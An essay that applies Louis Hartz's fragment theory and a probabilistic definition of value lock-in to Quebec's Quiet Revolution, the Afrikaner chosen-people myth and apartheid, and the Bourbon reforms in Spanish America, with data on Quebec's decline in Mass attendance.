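# Settler societies that broke from their founding values: Quebec, South Africa and Latin America

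## Settler fragments, founder lock-in and what counts as a break

A settler society is one that emigrants founded, often on land where other people already lived, and that the emigrants' descendants came to run. Examples include the United States, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the countries of Latin America. In 1964 the American political scientist Louis Hartz published a general theory of settler societies. He argued that each began as a part of European society that had separated from the rest, and that each kept that part's political outlook long after Europe's politics had changed. Hartz called such a society a fragment. His theory mainly explains why fragments change so little, so a few cases are hard for it to explain. Quebec lost its Catholic order within about two decades of 1960. White South Africa negotiated away its monopoly of power between 1990 and 1994. Latin America threw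 off Spanish and Portuguese rule in the nineteenth century, though scholars still disagree about whether much else changed.

Kenneth McRae, a Canadian political scientist, wrote the chapter on Canada for Hartz's book in 1961, before the book was published. Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's long-serving conservative premier, had died in 1959, and the province was already starting to change. McRae (1979) later wrote in *Le concept de la societe fragmentaire de Louis Hartz* that the chapter made no serious attempt to analyse what had happened since Duplessis's death. The book therefore presented French Canada as an example of immobility just as it was starting to change. This would refute Hartz if he had thought the immobility permanent, but he did not.

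### How a fragment freezes

The theory grew out of Hartz's attempt to explain how the United States could be so liberal and so intolerant at once in the early 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies were hunting communists. In a 1955 book, he argued that American liberalism had never had a serious rival at home, so anyone who was not a liberal looked un-American. According to McRae, an article on Australia by one of Hartz's students then led him to consider other countries, and in January 1961 he and his future co-authors met for a few days in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work out a common approach.

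Hartz (1964) argued in *The Founding of New Societies* that the process starts with who leaves Europe. Emigrants come largely from one layer of society and share one outlook, and their opponents stay at home. The Puritans who sailed to New England, for example, escaped William Laud, the archbishop who was persecuting them.

Most of the theory rests on the claim that emigrants who leave their present opponents behind also escape opponents who do not exist yet. Hartz thought that European ideologies give rise to one another. The feudal order gave later radicals their sense of class, and also a memory of close community that socialists hoped to recover. English Whigs supplied the liberal formulas that the more radical Jacobins turned against them, and the Jacobins in turn inspired the socialists they came to fear. Without the earlier ideologies, the later ones never form. "Marx fades because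 of the fading of Laud," as Hartz put it. On this account the French Canadians missed more than the Americans did because they left earlier. They escaped the Enlightenment, and therefore Jacobinism and Marxism too. Even Australia, whose settlers brought a working-class radicalism, kept the radicalism of the period when they emigrated and never took to the doctrinaire socialism that followed in Britain.

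Without opponents, the settlers' outlook can develop more freely than it could in Europe. It also goes unnoticed, "sinking beneath the surface of thought to the level of an assumption". The first settlers still think of themselves as Europeans. Their grandchildren, who have never seen Europe, take the inherited ideology for the character of the nation: the American Way of Life, the French-Canadian spirit, Australian mateship. Hartz added that they honestly believe this. People then stop arguing over first principles because, in McRae's summary, one side has won all the battles by default.

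This mechanism works because rival outlooks never made the crossing, so nobody has to suppress them. But each new generation still has to learn the founding outlook, usually from a church, a school system or a ruling party. These carrier institutions make a fragment vulnerable in a way the basic theory leaves out, because people can capture them, reform them or stop attending.

Hartz sorted his fragments by the stage of European history at which they left Europe. Latin America and French Canada were feudal. The United States, English Canada and Dutch South Africa were liberal (he also wrote "bourgeois"). Australia and British South Africa were radical. Canada and South Africa therefore held two fragments each. Hartz meant these labels loosely. In *Restoration, Not Renovation*, a defence of the theory, Meynell (2006) stresses that Hartz used "feudal" and "liberal" as symbols for a style of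 political thought, so the theory doesn't depend on showing that American colonists had studied John Locke closely. McRae still had doubts about "feudal". He described French Canada as centralised, authoritarian and absolutist in the seventeenth-century sense, with one religion and with land held from seigneurs, though the frontier loosened all of this somewhat.

"Liberal" is a stranger label for Dutch South Africa, which kept slaves. It makes sense only as a description of how the settlers dealt with one another. Hartz argued that settlers applied their European ideology to relations with Africans and Indians, which it had never covered at home, and that Calvinism underlay slavery at the Cape. Where these peoples outnumber the settlers, they are an excluded majority, meaning that they live under the settler order, and often work for it, without political rights in it. Hartz listed contact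 with them among the things that can distort a fragment's ideology, but he gave much less attention to the possibility that they might one day end it.

### The thaw Hartz expected

On the first page of his opening chapter, Hartz already says the freeze is ending. The fragments had fled the European revolution, but it was now coming back to them from Russia, China and elsewhere. "Their escape has turned out to be an illusion," he wrote, and they would have to outgrow the conservatism it had bred. A year earlier, in *American Historiography and Comparative Analysis*, Hartz (1963) had made the same argument about the United States alone. It had escaped from the world in the seventeenth century and been forced back in the twentieth, in what he called "the age of the reverse migration".

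McRae explained that the fragments could not stay isolated because technology was connecting the world. They would again meet the cultures they had left behind and would have to relearn how to live with ideological disagreement. This return of outside ideas, goods and people is called renewed contact. Hartz expected it to bring tension, outbreaks of brutal intolerance and painful readjustment. In a passage that Meynell quotes, the fragment's reactionary wears himself out in "a thousand Treason Trials, clerical excommunications, and congressional investigations", while the alien idea keeps coming closer. Meynell also finds in Hartz a hope that Americans' individualism would eventually lead them to reject their conformism and let other ideologies in.

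Hartz deserves credit for predicting the direction of change in Quebec and South Africa at a time when it was easy to suppose that neither would change. But his forecast was otherwise thin on detail. He didn't say when the fragments would change or in what order, and McRae, who was sympathetic to him, remarked that Hartz was not particularly explicit about what rediscovering pluralism would lead to. Both a crackdown and a collapse would fit the forecast, so few events could have counted against it.

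The fragments may also have been less isolated than the theory assumes. The historian S. F. Wise, whose criticisms McRae reports, pointed out that British North America stayed in touch with Europe throughout the nineteenth century. If contact never stopped, its return cannot explain much. This objection is strongest for English Canada, the main subject of Wise's work. French Canadians did lose their political tie to France when Britain conquered the colony, but they then spent two centuries beside an English-speaking fragment with a different, liberal ideology. McRae thought Hartz's followers had neglected how the two fragments affected each other.

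Hartz's critics and defenders disagree most directly about French Canada. In *Hartz-Horowitz at Twenty*, Forbes (1987) argued that the theory's basic weaknesses are easiest to see there, because its concepts distort the place of religion and deny that French Canadians had a liberal tradition of their own. Wiseman (1988) replied in *A Note on "Hartz-Horowitz at Twenty"* that the theory is comparative, and that nineteenth-century French-Canadian liberalism looks weak compared with liberalism in other countries. In *Rejoinder to "A Note on 'Hartz-Horowitz at Twenty'"*, Forbes (1988) added that calling Quebec a rural society until 1960 cannot rescue the theory, because Quebec was not one.

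Attempts to settle such questions by measurement had made little progress when McRae surveyed them. Three political scientists at the University of Windsor analysed the content of the debates that led to Canadian Confederation and found no particular support for Hartz, though McRae doubted that those debates were a good place to look for general ideology. The political scientist André Bélanger thought he saw the first small cracks in the fragment in the Quebec ideologies of the 1930s, a generation before Duplessis died.

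This probably rules out the strong version of the thesis, in which a fragment has no rival ideas at all. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which one outlook dominated and its rivals existed but could not win. That version is enough to raise the question of lock-in.

### Whether a value that fell was ever locked in

Founding values are the beliefs about authority, religion, rank and membership that the first settlers built into a society's institutions. Founder lock-in means that those values last and others are unlikely to replace them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful account of what "unlikely" means here. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could make values last for millions of years. Its definition applies to any society, whether or not that argument is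 right.

They define a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. They judge this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined hyper-informed observer rather than that of people living at the time. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats as random only what is effectively unpredictable, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet conceived.

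The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future being "almost impossible to change". This definition requires one to say who could change them. Suppose the church runs a province's schools, and their pupils grow up wanting the church to run them. They could change this at any election, but for generations they will not. A definition based on ability leaves it unclear whether the arrangement is locked in. A definition based on probability avoids this problem because the observer only has to say how likely the arrangement is to last.

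On a probabilistic definition, a value that held for two hundred years and then fell may still have been locked in. Even if an observer is right to give such values a 95 per cent chance of lasting, about one in twenty will fail, so a single failure does not show that the estimate was wrong.

Two hundred years of survival don't prove lock-in either, because that is too short a record to distinguish a very stable order from a moderately lucky one. Suppose a settler order has a one in 300 chance of collapsing in any given year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − 1/300)ⁿ, which is about 51 per cent for two centuries but only about 3.5 per cent for a thousand years.

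A constant yearly risk is of course unrealistic, and if Hartz was right it is unrealistic in an interesting way. The risk should be very low while the fragment is isolated and jump once contact resumes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have room for this, since they allow that an institution can be stable in the face of some things and not others. So the useful answer for a fragment is conditional. Its founding values may have been locked in against rivals from inside and wide open to pressure from outside. Whether they were locked in without any condition depends on what the observer would have said about the isolation. Anyone who had watched a million civilisations would presumably have seen a great many steamships and radios arrive, and would have bet against isolation lasting. On that reading the long-run uncertainty never fell very far, and the fragments had a hold on the next few generations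 only. (For global values, the authors have a vastly longer scale in mind: a lock-in that eventually ends still counts, provided it lasts millions of years.)

Real observers do much worse than the imaginary one. In 1943 the historian Arthur Lower gave a presidential address to the Canadian Historical Association that McRae singled out as a remarkable case of explaining Canada by its inherited cultures. *Two invocations of the Canadian Identity* recounts that Lower thought Quebec could not change, and that English Canadians would go on running its industry until the French gave up their whole attitude to life. The one exception he allowed, with some sarcasm, was that the Quebec state might adopt a paternalistic socialism that gave intellectuals the jobs they wanted as managers of public factories. The next year the Quebec government expropriated several power companies to create Hydro-Québec,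 and twenty years after the address it was expanding the venture massively. Although Lower knew Quebec well, he got his main forecast wrong and raised something close to the right one only sarcastically. The confidence of contemporaries is therefore poor evidence that a society was locked in, and a historian has to look at what happened when the society came under pressure.

### Four tests of a break

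"Revolution" is a poor term for the sudden end of the old order in these cases, because some definitions are too narrow and others too broad. Infoplease's *revolution* entry follows a common usage that requires violent change in values, institutions, social structure, leadership and policy all together, which would exclude Quebec. *Revolution Refining its Defining* quotes the historian Crane Brinton, who required only that one group suddenly replace another in charge of a government, a definition that a palace coup could meet. It contrasts his view with that of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who also required a change in the structure of society.

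A break, by contrast, is a change in founding values that is fast by comparison with the time they had lasted, and that reaches law, institutions and what people do or believe. It may be peaceful. Four tests help to identify one:

- Law: do the constitution, the statutes and the courts still uphold the founding values?
- Institutions: who runs the schools, the land registry and the police, and do they work to new rules? A carrier institution with the same staff and the same curriculum has not changed, whatever the statute book says.
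- Practice and belief: do people worship, marry, hire and vote differently, and do they give different answers when asked what they think?
- Who rules: do people whom the founding values kept out of authority now hold it?

A society counts as having broken from its founding values only if its law, its institutions, and its practices and beliefs have all changed. A change of rulers helps show how far a break has gone, but does not make one by itself. Hartz saw American independence as a change of rulers without a break. According to an essay on him in VQR, an American quarterly, he thought the colonists were fighting imperial restrictions, not a social order. They did abolish primogeniture and break up some loyalist estates, but he considered these changes marginal and thought the rebels were applying what the colonies already believed.

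No exact figure separates fast from slow, but twenty years is clearly fast when compared with two hundred, and a century clearly is not. Slow change with no identifiable turning point is drift. The distinction between drift and a break is not always clear, and McRae encountered a version of this problem. Two of Hartz's followers, David Bell and Louis Balthazar, had proposed that a few formative events, such as the British conquest of French Canada, set the course of a fragment's development. McRae could not see why one traumatic event should differ in kind from steady pressure over many years. He may well be right about causes, but this does not affect the tests, which date the change in values without identifying its cause.

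An invented colony illustrates these ideas. In 1700, four thousand members of a strict church settle an island. Their elders run the courts and the only school, and only church members may own land. The settlers bring in labourers, who soon outnumber them but cannot own land or vote.

In 1820 the landowners expel the governor sent from Europe and declare a republic. The elders keep the school and the labourers stay landless, so the island has new rulers but the same values. In 1900 the republic adopts a constitution that proclaims all inhabitants equal and renames the Council of Elders the Senate. This is a change of name only, because the same families fill the seats and a property rule keeps the labourers from voting. The decline in churchgoing among the settlers is drift, because it runs at about two percentage points a decade, from 95 per cent in 1800 to 65 per cent in 1950, and no one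 can name the year in which it turned.

Then, between 1950 and 1970, the courts strike down the property rule, the state takes over the schools and drops the catechism, churchgoing falls to 25 per cent, and labourers' children take seats in the Senate. By all four tests, an order that had lasted 250 years has ended within 20.

Two variations are harder to classify. Suppose churchgoing had already sunk to 30 per cent by 1950, while the elders still ran everything. The laws and the school would then have changed quickly but belief would not, because the reformers would have been removing an order that had already lost much of its support. Calling the whole change a break would be misleading, but we could only know this from figures on belief from well before the first new law. Or suppose a foreign power occupied the island in 1950 and imposed the same laws, while two-thirds of the settlers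 kept going to church and taught the catechism at home. The island would pass the test for law and probably the one for institutions, fail those for practice and belief, and quite possibly return to the old order when the occupiers left.

Every version of the verdict also assumes that the elders in 1950 were teaching the same catechism their ancestors had arrived with in 1700.

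## Whether the values that broke were the founders' own

Suppose instead that the elders rewrote their catechism in 1850, after a preacher from Europe persuaded them that the clergy should direct the island's whole life and not only its worship. The changes of 1950 to 1970 would still be fast, but they would have ended an order about a century old, so we would learn less from them about how long founders can fix their descendants' values. The island would already have dropped the founders' own view of the clergy in 1850, perhaps without the founders' great-grandchildren noticing.

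A value that looks ancient when a society abandons it may have one of three origins. It may be inherited, meaning that the founders held it and each generation taught it to the next. It may be a later generation's own justification for a structure the founders left, such as an office, a law or a ranking of people. Or it may be an invented tradition, a belief that a later generation adopted and then credited to the founders.

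When a society abandons a value it inherited from its founders, their hold on it has failed directly. The fall of an inherited structure is evidence about how long founders' institutions last, but not about their beliefs. The fall of an invented tradition tells us very little about lock-in, because the founders' actual beliefs had already given way. A society can contain all three, so each part of the old order needs to be dated separately.

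### Quebec's clergy before and after 1840

Quebec in 1960 was full of priests, nuns and church schools, but McRae gave a different picture of New France, the French colony that Britain conquered. McRae listed a Gallican tendency in its church, alongside royal authority, central control and seigneurial tenure. Gallicans were Catholics who accepted a large role for the French crown in running the church and resisted the pope's.

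Most of this disappeared long before 1960. The French king lost the colony at the conquest, and seigneurial tenure ended in 1854, according to Library and Archives Canada. The church stayed subordinate for some time. Its appointments still needed the Crown's approval under British rule, according to *State of the Nation or Community of Spirit* (2003). The ultramontanes, an increasingly active wing of the clergy, looked to Rome and wanted the church to have authority of its own.

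The Catholic Church in Quebec was short of priests and, at least around Montreal, of worshippers. *Rise in Catholic clerical power*, a 2011 post on the history blog richardjohnbr, gives figures drawn from several historians. The colony had one priest for every 750 Catholics in 1780 and one for every 1,834 in 1830. In Montreal during the 1830s, a third of adult burials had no religious ceremony, and only 36 per cent of parishioners at the parish church took communion at Easter, the most important service of the year.

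Ignace Bourget became bishop of Montreal in April 1840, two years after armed risings against British rule had failed. Rousseau (1986), in *Les missions populaires de 1840-42*, describes how he set out to convert his own flock. He brought in Charles de Forbin-Janson, the exiled bishop of Nancy, who had spent about fifteen years perfecting mass missions in France. Each mission used elaborate ceremonies and sermons, first on sin and damnation and then on consolation, to get everyone to confess. Bourget sent teams of extra priests to hear the confessions, and Rome had authorized them to deal immediately with sexual offences and irregular marriages that normally had to go to the bishop or the pope. In two years the missions reached at least 42 of the diocese's 105 parishes and about 100,000 people.

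The results were patchy at first. At Notre-Dame, Montreal's parish church, Easter communions rose by half. Ten other parishes have figures, all from after the mission, and in six of them between 31 and 67 per cent of people still missed Easter communion. Four years after his parish's apparently successful mission, the priest at Sainte-Scholastique complained that people wept, made promises and were soon what they had been before. Rousseau thinks temperance societies and devotional brotherhoods gradually got people to keep those promises. By the late 1860s fewer than 10 per cent in the Montreal region missed Easter communion. He calls the result a "Nation-Église", a nation and a church in one, which would last another century.

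Many of the church's institutions date from the same years. According to the Archdiocese of Montreal, the Oblates, a missionary order from France, arrived in 1841, and four women's orders began in the diocese between 1843 and 1848. Quebec had older orders, such as the Ursulines, who had taught girls since the seventeenth century, but much of the growth came late. Palard (2021), in *Impétueuse en France, tranquille au Québec*, counts 10,200 priests, brothers and nuns in 1901 and 47,100 in 1961, while the population only about tripled. In 1960 women's orders owned 58 per cent of the province's 206 public hospitals.

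This does not make clerical Quebec an invented tradition. French Canadians had been Catholic from the beginning, and Rousseau describes the movement as a revival that drew on chosen parts of that past. The 1830s may also have been an unusual low point. In 1780 the colony had more than twice as many priests per Catholic. Between 32 and 46 per cent took Easter communion in the four parishes with counts from just before the missions, but those parishes all lay in an area that Bourget may have picked because it was difficult.

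Bourget's church would count as part of French Canada's founding if that founding lasted until about 1850, but the case for such a late date is weak. Gad Horowitz, a Canadian political scientist who revised Hartz's theory, asked when each fragment's values had become fixed, and McRae's own answer for English Canada was about 1850. McRae chose that date because the first great wave of British immigration was ending then, whereas settlement from France had largely stopped by the conquest. Besides, almost any change could be counted as part of a founding that lasted two and a half centuries.

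Quebec is therefore best described as a society that inherited its church from the founders but developed the values around it later. New France left a single church with hardly any rivals among French speakers. The clergy gained independent authority, and religious practice became nearly universal, in the nineteenth century, so the authority and practice that fell after 1960 were about a hundred years old. Parish records from before the conquest could change this conclusion. If nine in ten people took Easter communion in 1740, and priests already had a comparable say over schools and public life, then Bourget was restoring an inherited value after half a century of decline.

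### A chosen people and a ranked colony

In South Africa the National Party won power in 1948 and made apartheid, a system of racial separation under white rule, state policy. Its leaders believed that God had placed the Afrikaners, the descendants of the Dutch-speaking settlers, at the tip of Africa for a purpose. Both they and their critics generally assumed that this belief had arrived with the first settlers in 1652. In *The fundamentalisation of Afrikaner Calvinism*, Ross compares the critics' version to the story of Rip van Winkle, with the Afrikaners sleeping for two centuries and waking with their old ideas intact. Hartz's frozen fragment is much the same idea.

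André du Toit, an Afrikaner opponent of nationalism, wrote a series of articles, including *No Chosen People* (1983), attacking the view that early Afrikaners believed they were a chosen people. He reexamined the passages cited as early evidence and, in Ross's summary, found that none of them showed such a belief. The first Afrikaner known to have called his people chosen did so in 1883. A significant group of intellectuals took up the idea only after Britain defeated the Boer republics in 1902, and it became common among nationalists in the 1930s. Before that, the claim that Afrikaners believed this had come mostly from their opponents. The missionary David Livingstone made it against the Boers of the Transvaal, and one of their leading ministers denied it.

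A recent Dutch theology eventually made the claim respectable. Abraham Kuyper, a clergyman who became prime minister of the Netherlands in 1901, taught that God rules directly over spheres of life such as the family and education, so the state may not come between believers and God's commands in those spheres. In the Netherlands, this teaching helped to justify separate Protestant and Catholic institutions under one state. In South Africa, the believers in question were all Afrikaners, which let theologians at Potchefstroom, in the Transvaal, turn a doctrine about a religious community into one about a nation after the defeat of 1902.

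Kuyper's Anti-Revolutionary Party was named for its opposition to the French Revolution. Forbin-Janson had developed his missions to win France back to the church after the same revolution. In Hartz's theory, French Canada and Dutch South Africa froze partly because their settlers had left Europe before 1789. But both later took much of their outlook from Europeans who were fighting the consequences of 1789, which is hard to reconcile with the isolation the theory depends on.

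Even the strict Calvinism seems to have been largely new. In 1714 a visiting clergyman counted 88 church members in Cape Town, apparently none of them on the colony's governing council. Fewer than half of the white adults of the period joined the church, and some farmers lived hundreds of miles from the nearest church building. Piety grew in the nineteenth century under ministers who were often Scots and had usually studied for a few terms in the Netherlands, and a revival in the 1860s took hold in at least 25 congregations. The movement was almost entirely unpolitical. But Ross argues that Kuyper's ideas could only have spread among people who were already strict Calvinists, so the nationalists had existing beliefs to build on.

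Du Toit's case rests partly on the lack of early sources that call the Afrikaners a chosen people. Ross admits that it is difficult to demonstrate the absence of something as intangible as religious feeling. If someone found a farmer's diary from 1790 that called the Afrikaners chosen, the belief would have to be dated earlier, but it would take many such diaries to show that it was common.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on theology, is that the settlers lived in a ranked society almost from the start. Ekama's *I do not want to be silent* dates the first slave ships to 1658, six years after the Dutch East India Company founded the settlement. By 1711 the colony's 1,771 enslaved people slightly outnumbered the burghers, or free settlers. In the 1730s there were 4,709 enslaved people and 3,074 burghers. These counts leave out the Khoikhoi and San, who lived there before the settlers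 came. They lost land and livestock in a series of wars, and more and more of them worked for the settlers. From 1715 the Company supported the commandos, groups of armed settlers who rode out against them. In the 1770s commandos were killing San men and capturing children, whom farmers then used as unfree labour.

Religion mattered here mainly as a sign of membership in white society, which was open only to Christians. Ross mentions parents who bribed a minister to baptise their children.

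In South Africa, the idea of a chosen people was an invented tradition, but the ranking of settlers above everyone else was inherited. Ross suggests that whites still had to re-create their social order after Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s. Apartheid had been state policy for less than fifty years when it ended, but the ranking beneath it went back more than three hundred. The end of white rule is therefore better evidence about founder lock-in than apartheid's start in 1948 would suggest.

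It is less certain how far the early ranking was based on race. Ekama notes that historians have been interested in how open race relations were in early Cape society. If court and land records showed that baptised former slaves commonly held burghers' rights and lost them only in the nineteenth century, then racial rank was a later construction too. The founders' descendants would have added the colour bar to the slavery and dispossession that the founders began.

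### The empire that the Bourbons had already rebuilt

Many of the men who led Spanish America to independence were born before the provincial government they overthrew was set up. Spain's Habsburg kings, who reigned until 1700, had ruled the empire loosely. Outside the main cities, local officers called corregidores held authority. *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire* (Chiovelli, Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) describes how, from the late seventeenth century, corregidores bought their posts from the crown and recovered the money by forcing indigenous people to buy goods at inflated prices. One corregidor paid 16,000 pesos for a post that carried 4,000 in total salary, and reported 99,000 from forced sales. Creoles, the American-born descendants of the Spanish colonisers, lent corregidores the money for their posts and supplied the goods. They also owned most of the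 mines, mills and farms where indigenous people had to work to pay for the goods.

Lynch, in *The Institutional Framework of Colonial Spanish America*, calls the wider arrangement between crown agents and colonial elites a "bureaucratic compromise". According to *The Enlightenment and Bourbon Reforms*, a page from Mexico's national history institute (INAH), colonists had a formula for unwelcome royal edicts: "They shall be obeyed, but not executed."

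The Bourbons, a French dynasty, took the Spanish throne in 1700 and dismantled much of this in the second half of the century. They banned the sale of offices in 1750. In 1767 they expelled the Jesuits, many of whom were sons of creoles, as the University of Notre Dame points out. Britain's capture of Havana in 1762 had convinced Charles III that he needed more revenue and stronger defences, and his minister José de Gálvez adopted a French office, the intendant, to get them. Between 1782 and 1787 the crown put intendants in charge of new provinces across most of the empire. They earned 6,000 pesos a year, compared with 1,380 for the average corregidor before them, and had no fixed term. The crown preferred candidates from Spain. It also replaced the corregidores with new deputies and banned the forced sales.

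Intendants reached different places in different years, so *Bourbon Reforms, State Capacity, and Revolution in the Spanish Empire* (Chiovelli, Fergusson and colleagues, 2025) could compare 85 royal treasuries as each came under the new system. Crown revenue rose by about 30 per cent, and indigenous rebellions became rarer. But the reform displeased creoles. In baptism records for about 350,000 boys, the share named after the viceroy fell once intendants arrived, and the fall was entirely among creole families. Provinces where revenue had risen most also had more revolutionary activity between 1807 and 1811, judging by letters in the colonial archive. Biographies of notable people support the same conclusion. But present-day Colombia, which never got intendants because Gálvez died first, rebelled anyway. The reform probably added to creole anger without being necessary for independence.

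Richard Morse, who wrote on Latin America for Hartz's book, traced the region's institutions to the sixteenth-century Spanish state, which was still largely medieval. *The Reconstruction of Nineteenth-Century Politics in Spanish America* classes this as cultural determinism, and the Bourbon reforms support that criticism to some extent. Ministers in Madrid remade most of Spanish America's provinces in five years, which they could hardly have done if the sixteenth century had fixed its government for good. The Habsburg compromise was not the founders' own either. Corregidores had replaced the encomienda, through which the crown first ruled indigenous people indirectly, and the sale of corregidores' posts began well over a century after the conquest.

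The Bourbons kept the viceroys, the high courts and the poll tax on indigenous people, which now brought in more revenue. Spanish America is thus another case of an inherited structure, a crown ruling over ranked peoples, that successive governments used for their own ends. Removing the king or the ranks would have changed that structure, but removing the intendants would not have. This conclusion could change if most creole petitions from 1808 to 1811 invoked the conquerors' original rights and asked for the old understanding with the king. In that case, an inherited value had survived the Bourbons, and independence began as an attempt to restore it.

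## What changed in Quebec after 1960, and how fast

In the 1950s, the church that Ignace Bourget and his successors built still ran much of French-speaking Quebec. According to Laperrière's *Entre noirceur et lumière* (2006), it controlled most of the education system, from primary schools to universities, and religious orders held most of the large hospitals and orphanages. People had Epiphany and All Saints' Day off work, ate no meat on Fridays and could say the rosary with the archbishop of Montreal over the radio. Quebec had no education ministry. According to Tremblay-Auger's *Institutions and Rapid Religious Reversals* (2024), a council under religious control oversaw the schools, and a Catholic charity, the Society of Saint Vincent de Paul, handed out most social assistance.

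Most of the charity's money came from the government, and many other church institutions also depended on public funds, which gave the premier leverage over the church. Maurice Duplessis, who governed from 1936 to 1939 and again from 1944 to 1959, used discretionary spending to support religious bodies and sometimes to pressure them. He also used the state against the church's rivals. In 1946 he had a Montreal restaurant owner, Frank Roncarelli, stripped of his liquor licence for paying the bail of fellow Jehovah's Witnesses. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Duplessis by six to three in 1959.

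### The reforms in order

Duplessis died in 1959. His successor, Paul Sauvé, also of the National Union, began to change course, but his tenure was so short that his programme became known as the "100 days revolution". Jean Lesage's Liberals won the provincial election in 1960, and the years of reform that followed are called the Quiet Revolution.

In 1961 the province began paying for hospital care through public insurance, so even hospitals owned by nuns now got most of their money from the government. The same year it appointed a commission on education under a priest, Alphonse-Marie Parent. It created the education ministry in 1964, though Tremblay-Auger gives the date as 1961, the year the commission started. According to Tremblay-Auger, the government also took control of hospitals and social services from religious organisations in 1964.

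The National Union, Duplessis's old party, won back power in 1966 and kept it until 1970. It continued the reforms, which suggests that most voters did more than put up with a Liberal project. In 1969 it passed a Social Aid Act that made it easier to distribute welfare on a secular basis. Quebec adopted a charter of human rights in 1975. Some religious forms survived, including school boards that remained officially Catholic or Protestant until 1998.

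### How many Quebecers went to Mass before 1960

The sources disagree about how many Quebecers attended church regularly before 1960, so the size of the later decline is uncertain. Flatt (2017), in *Secularization in la Belle Province*, reports that 88 per cent of Quebec Catholics attended weekly in 1957, citing the sociologist Reginald Bibby. But according to *The Decline of the Catholic Religion*, a page on the history website La Révolution tranquille, 40 per cent of Quebecers in the 1950s no longer went regularly to Mass at their parish church.

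The website gives the second figure for Quebecers in general, not just for Montreal, where practice was lower than elsewhere by the 1970s. The figure fits what the province's bishops told the Pope. Christianity Today's *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984) reports that they put regular attendance across Quebec at 60 per cent in 1960.

The two figures probably measure different things. Gallup's polls of the period asked people whether they had been to church in the last seven days, and people tend to overstate how often they go. Bibby and Archambault (2008), in *La religion à la carte au Québec*, quote a researcher who recalls that "regular" attendance in the 1960s meant every Sunday of the year. Someone who missed Mass a few times each winter could easily count as a churchgoer in a poll but not in the bishops' report. Better numbers may not exist. Warren (2014),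 in *Grandeur et déclin d'une science au service de l'Église*, quotes the sociologist Jean-Charles Falardeau complaining in 1951 that nobody had studied French Canadians' religious practice in depth. Five years later a reviewer still saw little point in studying it in Quebec, presumably because nearly everyone went to Mass.

Even by the bishops' figure, most Catholics were regular churchgoers when Lesage took office, so the old order still had a following when the reforms began. The decline may nevertheless have begun before 1960. If parish headcounts showed attendance at Mass falling from, say, 85 per cent in 1948 to 60 per cent in 1959, that would date the start of the change to Duplessis's time.

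### A decade of leaving, then a slow decline

*La langue gardienne de la religion / La religion gardienne de la langue ?* (Meunier, Wilkins-Laflamme and Grenier, 2013) covers the longest period. The share of Quebec Catholics who said they went to Mass every Sunday fell from 80 per cent in 1965 to 12.4 per cent in Statistics Canada's 2010 General Social Survey.

Most of that fall came early. Bibby polled Canadian adults by post every five years from 1975 to 2005, and in 1975 only 51 per cent of Quebec Catholics attended at least once a month. Weekly attendance could not have been higher than that, so if the two surveys are comparable, it had fallen by at least 29 points in ten years. Monthly attendance fell another 27 points over the next thirty years, to 24 per cent in 2005.

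Bibby and Archambault's breakdown by age helps to explain this pattern. Almost everyone who was an adult in 1965 had been born before 1946. In 1975, 59 per cent of Quebec Catholics in that generation still attended at least monthly, and in 2005 the figure was 53 per cent. So a sizeable minority of older Catholics seem to have stopped going within about ten years, while most of the others kept the habit for life. Their children hardly took it up. Among those born between 1946 and 1965, attendance was 31 per cent in 1975 and 12 per cent in 2005. (These are small samples. The 2005 survey reached 378 people in Quebec, which gives a margin of error of about six points for the province and more for each generation.)

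Attendance at religious services fell earlier in Montreal than in the rest of Quebec, but the rest of the province later caught up. In 1975, 37 per cent of Montreal residents attended at least monthly, compared with 50 per cent elsewhere in Quebec. By 2005, both figures were just over 20 per cent.

### Priests, weddings and births

Quebec ordained 127 priests in 1963, the peak year, and 17 in 1988, according to Pinto's figures from the records of Canada's Catholic bishops. The number of diocesan priests fell much more slowly, from about 8,800 in 1966 to 6,400 in 1988 and 2,700 in 2005. Ordinations are the better guide to when the change happened, because a man ordained in 1955 might well serve until 1995. Pinto's figures are more plausible than the table of clergy in La Révolution tranquille, which lists 46,000 priests and 45,000 nuns in 1961. That table cannot be right, since Palard counted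 47,100 priests, brothers and nuns together in that year.

Catholic weddings fell from 90.6 per cent of all marriages in Quebec in 1968 to 31.6 per cent in 2007, according to Meunier and colleagues, who compared diocesan records with the province's marriage statistics. The 1968 figure somewhat overstates attachment to the church, since Quebec had no civil marriage until the end of the 1960s and unbelieving couples had to find a minister of some religion. But the figures leave out the many couples who later did not marry at all. In the 2006 census, 35 per cent of Quebec couples were living together unmarried, the highest share in Canada.

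Quebec's birth rate also fell. Tremblay-Auger, citing the demographers Krull and Trovato, describes the drop as one of the fastest on record, taking Quebec from above the rest of Canada to below it. The drop alone is weak evidence about religion, because birth rates were falling in most rich countries once the pill arrived, but it is stronger evidence when combined with Catholics' views on the church's rules. In Bibby's 2005 survey, 84 per cent of Quebec Catholics who still went to Mass at least monthly approved of artificial contraception, and 80 per cent approved of sex outside marriage.

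### Still Catholic

Quebecers continued to call themselves Catholic even as church attendance collapsed. The table shows weekly attendance from Meunier and colleagues, monthly attendance from Bibby and Archambault, and the share of residents who told Statistics Canada they were Catholic.

| Decade | Quebec Catholics attending Mass | Quebec residents who call themselves Catholic |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 80% weekly (1965) | 88% (1961) |
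| 1970s | 51% at least monthly (1975) | 87% (1971) |
| 1990s | 39% at least monthly (1990) | 86% (1991) |
| 2000s | 24% at least monthly (2005) | 83% (2001) |
| 2010s | 12.4% weekly (2010) | 74.7% (2011) |
| 2020s | | 53.8% (2021) |

Catholic identity therefore held for about 35 years after churchgoing began to collapse. Even Quebec Catholics who attended less than weekly remained attached to their religion. When Bibby asked them in 2000 whether they would consider switching to another religious tradition, 97 per cent said no. Parents also kept having their children baptised. Meunier and colleagues' figures imply that the church baptised about 87 per cent of newborns in 1968, and it still baptised 74.8 per cent in 2001. The researchers call this "cultural religion", in which the church is a national tradition and a place to mark births and deaths.

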